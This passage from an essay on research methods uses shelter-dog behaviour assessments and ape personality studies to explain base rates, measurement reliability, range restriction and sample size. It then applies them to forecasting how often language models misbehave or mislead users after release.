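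Later research partly supports the critique. McGuire, Orantes and colleagues (2020), in *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles*, surveyed the adopters of 139 dogs from a New York shelter that tests whether dogs guard food and toys. Of the flagged dogs, 9 of 19 (47%) growled, snapped or bit at home when someone took away an object they valued, compared with 13 of 117 unflagged dogs (11%). Specificity was 91%, far better than the borrowed 36%, but sensitivity was only 41%. Most of the dogs that reacted only growled. Adopters reported snapping or biting for four dogs, and the shelter had flagged only one of them.

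The shelter also told adopters which dogs it had flagged and gave them training tips. This criterion contamination may have made the test look worse than it was, because the advice may have stopped some dogs from guarding.

The replies to Patronek and Bradley mostly defend a more modest use of the tests. Sheila D'Arpino, research director at the animal charity Maddie's Fund (2016), said the message was to keep assessing dogs, but to put friendly ones up for adoption at once instead of spending resources on testing them. Paterson, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters*, accept that the tests predict problem behaviour weakly, but think the tests help when staff combine them with the previous owner's account and their own observations. The ASPCA, an American charity, similarly wants reports from several sources before a shelter puts a dog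 down, unless the dog's aggression is egregious (*Position Statement on Shelter Dog Behavior Assessments*).

A second source helps. Suppose 5% of dogs are dangerous and a shelter has two independent tests, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Of 1,000 dogs, 32 of the 50 dangerous ones and 38 of the 950 harmless ones fail both tests. Flagging only dogs that fail both, instead of relying on one test, raises the share of flagged dogs that are dangerous from 17% to 46%, but the shelter misses 18 dangerous dogs instead of 10. Two keepers who talk to each other are not independent, so their agreement would help less.

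Patronek was a paid consultant to the National Canine Research Council, which campaigns on behalf of dogs, and Bradley was its employee. These ties are a reason to check their choice of figures, but the arithmetic is right. According to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *Study: Shelter behavior assessments not valid* (2019), Patronek's team wanted a moratorium only on using the tests as the sole determinant of a dog's fate.

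For language models, the same arithmetic applies to a warning about a particular release. If 5% of releases led to a serious incident, and a trait score had 80% sensitivity and specificity, roughly five of every six releases it flagged would have no serious incident. The formula for deaths works roughly for any rare event, so finding a link as strong as 0.66 would take about 45 incidents, or 900 releases. A test based on misbehaviour rates needs far fewer releases, because every release has a rate to measure.

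### Inconsistent ratings and similar subjects

Errors in the ratings or in the record of the outcome make a real link look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between a trait and an outcome is 0.40. If the reliability is 0.60 for the rating, as it was for conscientiousness in the Japanese chimpanzees, and 0.62 for the outcome, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.24. They would need about 130 subjects to detect it 80% of the time, compared with 47 if they could measure the trait and the outcome perfectly. In a survival study, the number of deaths needed is the number needed with a perfectly reliable rating, divided by the actual reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, detecting a true hazard ratio of 0.66 takes 76 deaths instead of 45.

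Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to correct a result for unreliability. When Contreras corrected the correlations between models' questionnaire scores and human ratings, the one for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71. Those for the other four dimensions stayed between −0.18 and 0.26.

A narrow range of subjects also shrinks a correlation. If u is the spread of ratings in the study divided by the spread in the whole population, and r is the correlation in the whole population, then

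correlation in the study = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the sample has half the usual spread, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.28, and the number of subjects needed rises from 29 to about 100.

Clay, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Do Behaviour Assessments in a Shelter Predict the Behaviour of Dogs Post-Adoption?*, compared the test results of 123 Australian shelter dogs with what their new owners reported a month after adoption. Friendliness and fear in the shelter predicted similar behaviour at home. The test didn't predict aggression, but Clay and colleagues acknowledge that their study couldn't assess whether the test can predict it, because the shelter didn't offer aggressive dogs for adoption. Of 955 tested dogs, the shelter had scheduled 50 for euthanasia and sent 133 for training.

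Developers narrow the range of released models in the same way, as OpenAI will if it blocks updates that its testers dislike.

Choosing subjects from the extremes of a trait makes its link to later outcomes look stronger. In the second virus experiment, Capitanio and colleagues took monkeys from the top and bottom of the sociability ranking. This helps find a link with few animals, but the correlations will be larger than in an ordinary colony.

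### What counts as one subject among models

Chimpanzees are easy to count, but a researcher studying language models could count every model, every version of a model, every persona (a character that a prompt assigns to the model) or every run as a separate subject. The right choice depends on the question. A study of a hundred personas on one model can show whether personas that score higher for caution act more cautiously, but it can't show whether the more cautious of two models is safer, because it includes only one model.

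Contreras collected more than 250,000 questionnaire answers but counted each of the 25 models once, so a correlation had to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. Treating the 30 runs of each model as separate subjects would have raised the sample to 750 and lowered that threshold to 0.07. The average correlation with human ratings, 0.09, would then have looked significant.

Even 25 independent models are few. The number needed to find a correlation r 80% of the time is approximately

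n = 7.85 / (artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is close to r itself when r is small. With 25 models, only a true correlation of about 0.53 or more is found that often, and a true correlation of 0.20 would take about 194 models. Few traits predict anything important in people as strongly as 0.53.

The 25 models are also unlikely to be independent. Models from one developer share training data, methods and staff, so they resemble each other as relatives do. If there are m models in each family, the sample is worth about

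25 / (1 + (m − 1) × s × b)

independent models, where s is the correlation between family members' scores and b is the correlation between their behaviour. Take five families of five models, with b = 0.6. If members of a family get practically the same score (s = 1), the 25 models are worth about 7, and only a correlation of nearly 0.9 would reliably show up. If s is also 0.6, they are worth about 10.

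Contreras had a better spread, with 25 models from 17 developers, and repeated the analysis once for each developer, leaving out that developer's models. The conclusions about behaviour held. But without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity dimension's match with the original dropped to 0.61, below the usual standard of 0.95 for calling two dimensions the same.

Millions of conversations don't solve this problem. They make each model's misbehaviour rate more precise, but they don't add models.

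### How many conversations a rate needs

Precision still matters because even large samples contain few cases of a rare behaviour. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies and the next in 15. To detect this change 80% of the time, researchers need about 800,000 replies from each model, which would include about 80 cases from the first and 120 from the second. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models. An even split would give them 325,000 per model and less than a 50% chance of detecting such a change.

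A count of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in 100,000 independent replies is (1 − p)^100,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = −ln(0.05) / 100,000 ≈ 0.00003

or 0.003%. So a behaviour that never appears in 100,000 conversations could still occur in 3 of every 100,000. A service that produces 100 million replies a day would then produce 3,000 cases a day. If the grader recognises only half of the real cases, the limit doubles to 0.006%.

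Williams and colleagues used about the same threshold when they registered a prediction that ChatGPT would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of roughly 0.003% or higher. Including a threshold was sensible, because no sample of ordinary size could support a prediction of no new misbehaviour at all.

### A workable design

Suppose researchers want to know whether judges' ratings of a model's honesty predict how often it misleads users after release. They could proceed as follows:

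1. Before each release, have judges rate the final version's honesty from ordinary conversations. The judges should not know its benchmark results.
2. Put a forecast on record with a date. It should name the behaviours to count, the formula, the expected direction and the result that would count as a failure.
3. After release, have graders who haven't seen the ratings count misleading replies, and divide by the number of replies in which the model could have misled someone in that way.
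4. Check whether the rating improves on a forecast from the previous model's rate and the new model's general capability.
5. Keep the formula fixed and repeat the test on models that didn't exist when the researchers chose it.

The previous rate is hard to beat as a predictor, as OpenAI's researchers found with their simulation. The test also has to account for general capability, which can confound the scores of language models as age can for apes.

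One way to make both comparisons, and to reduce the family problem, is to study changes from one version to the next:

change in ln(rate) = a + c × (change in capability) + d × (change in honesty rating)

Anything that stays the same across a developer's models, such as a generally cautious style, cancels out. If honesty ratings predict later outcomes, d should be negative.

But changes are noisier than scores. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.80 and successive versions' ratings correlate at 0.60, the reliability of the change is only (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50. Increasing the ratings' reliability to 0.95 raises this to 0.88. That would be very hard with apes, since a zoo has a limited number of keepers who know each animal. With a language model, researchers can collect more conversations and pay more judges, so this is their cheapest improvement.

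Getting enough model changes over time is harder. OpenAI released four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 over seven months, which is three changes, or about five a year. Five developers working at that pace and sharing their records would produce about 25 changes a year. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 between the honesty rating and misbehaviour, after allowing for capability, would take about 86 changes. Collecting them would take the five developers about three and a half years, and a developer working alone about 17 years.

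The replication can be simpler. For each new model, the researchers record whether adding the honesty rating to the formula raises or lowers the predicted rate. If the rating doesn't improve prediction, they will be right about half the time, and the chance of being right for at least 18 of 25 models is about 2%. The most convincing replication would use models from developers whose models were not in the first test.
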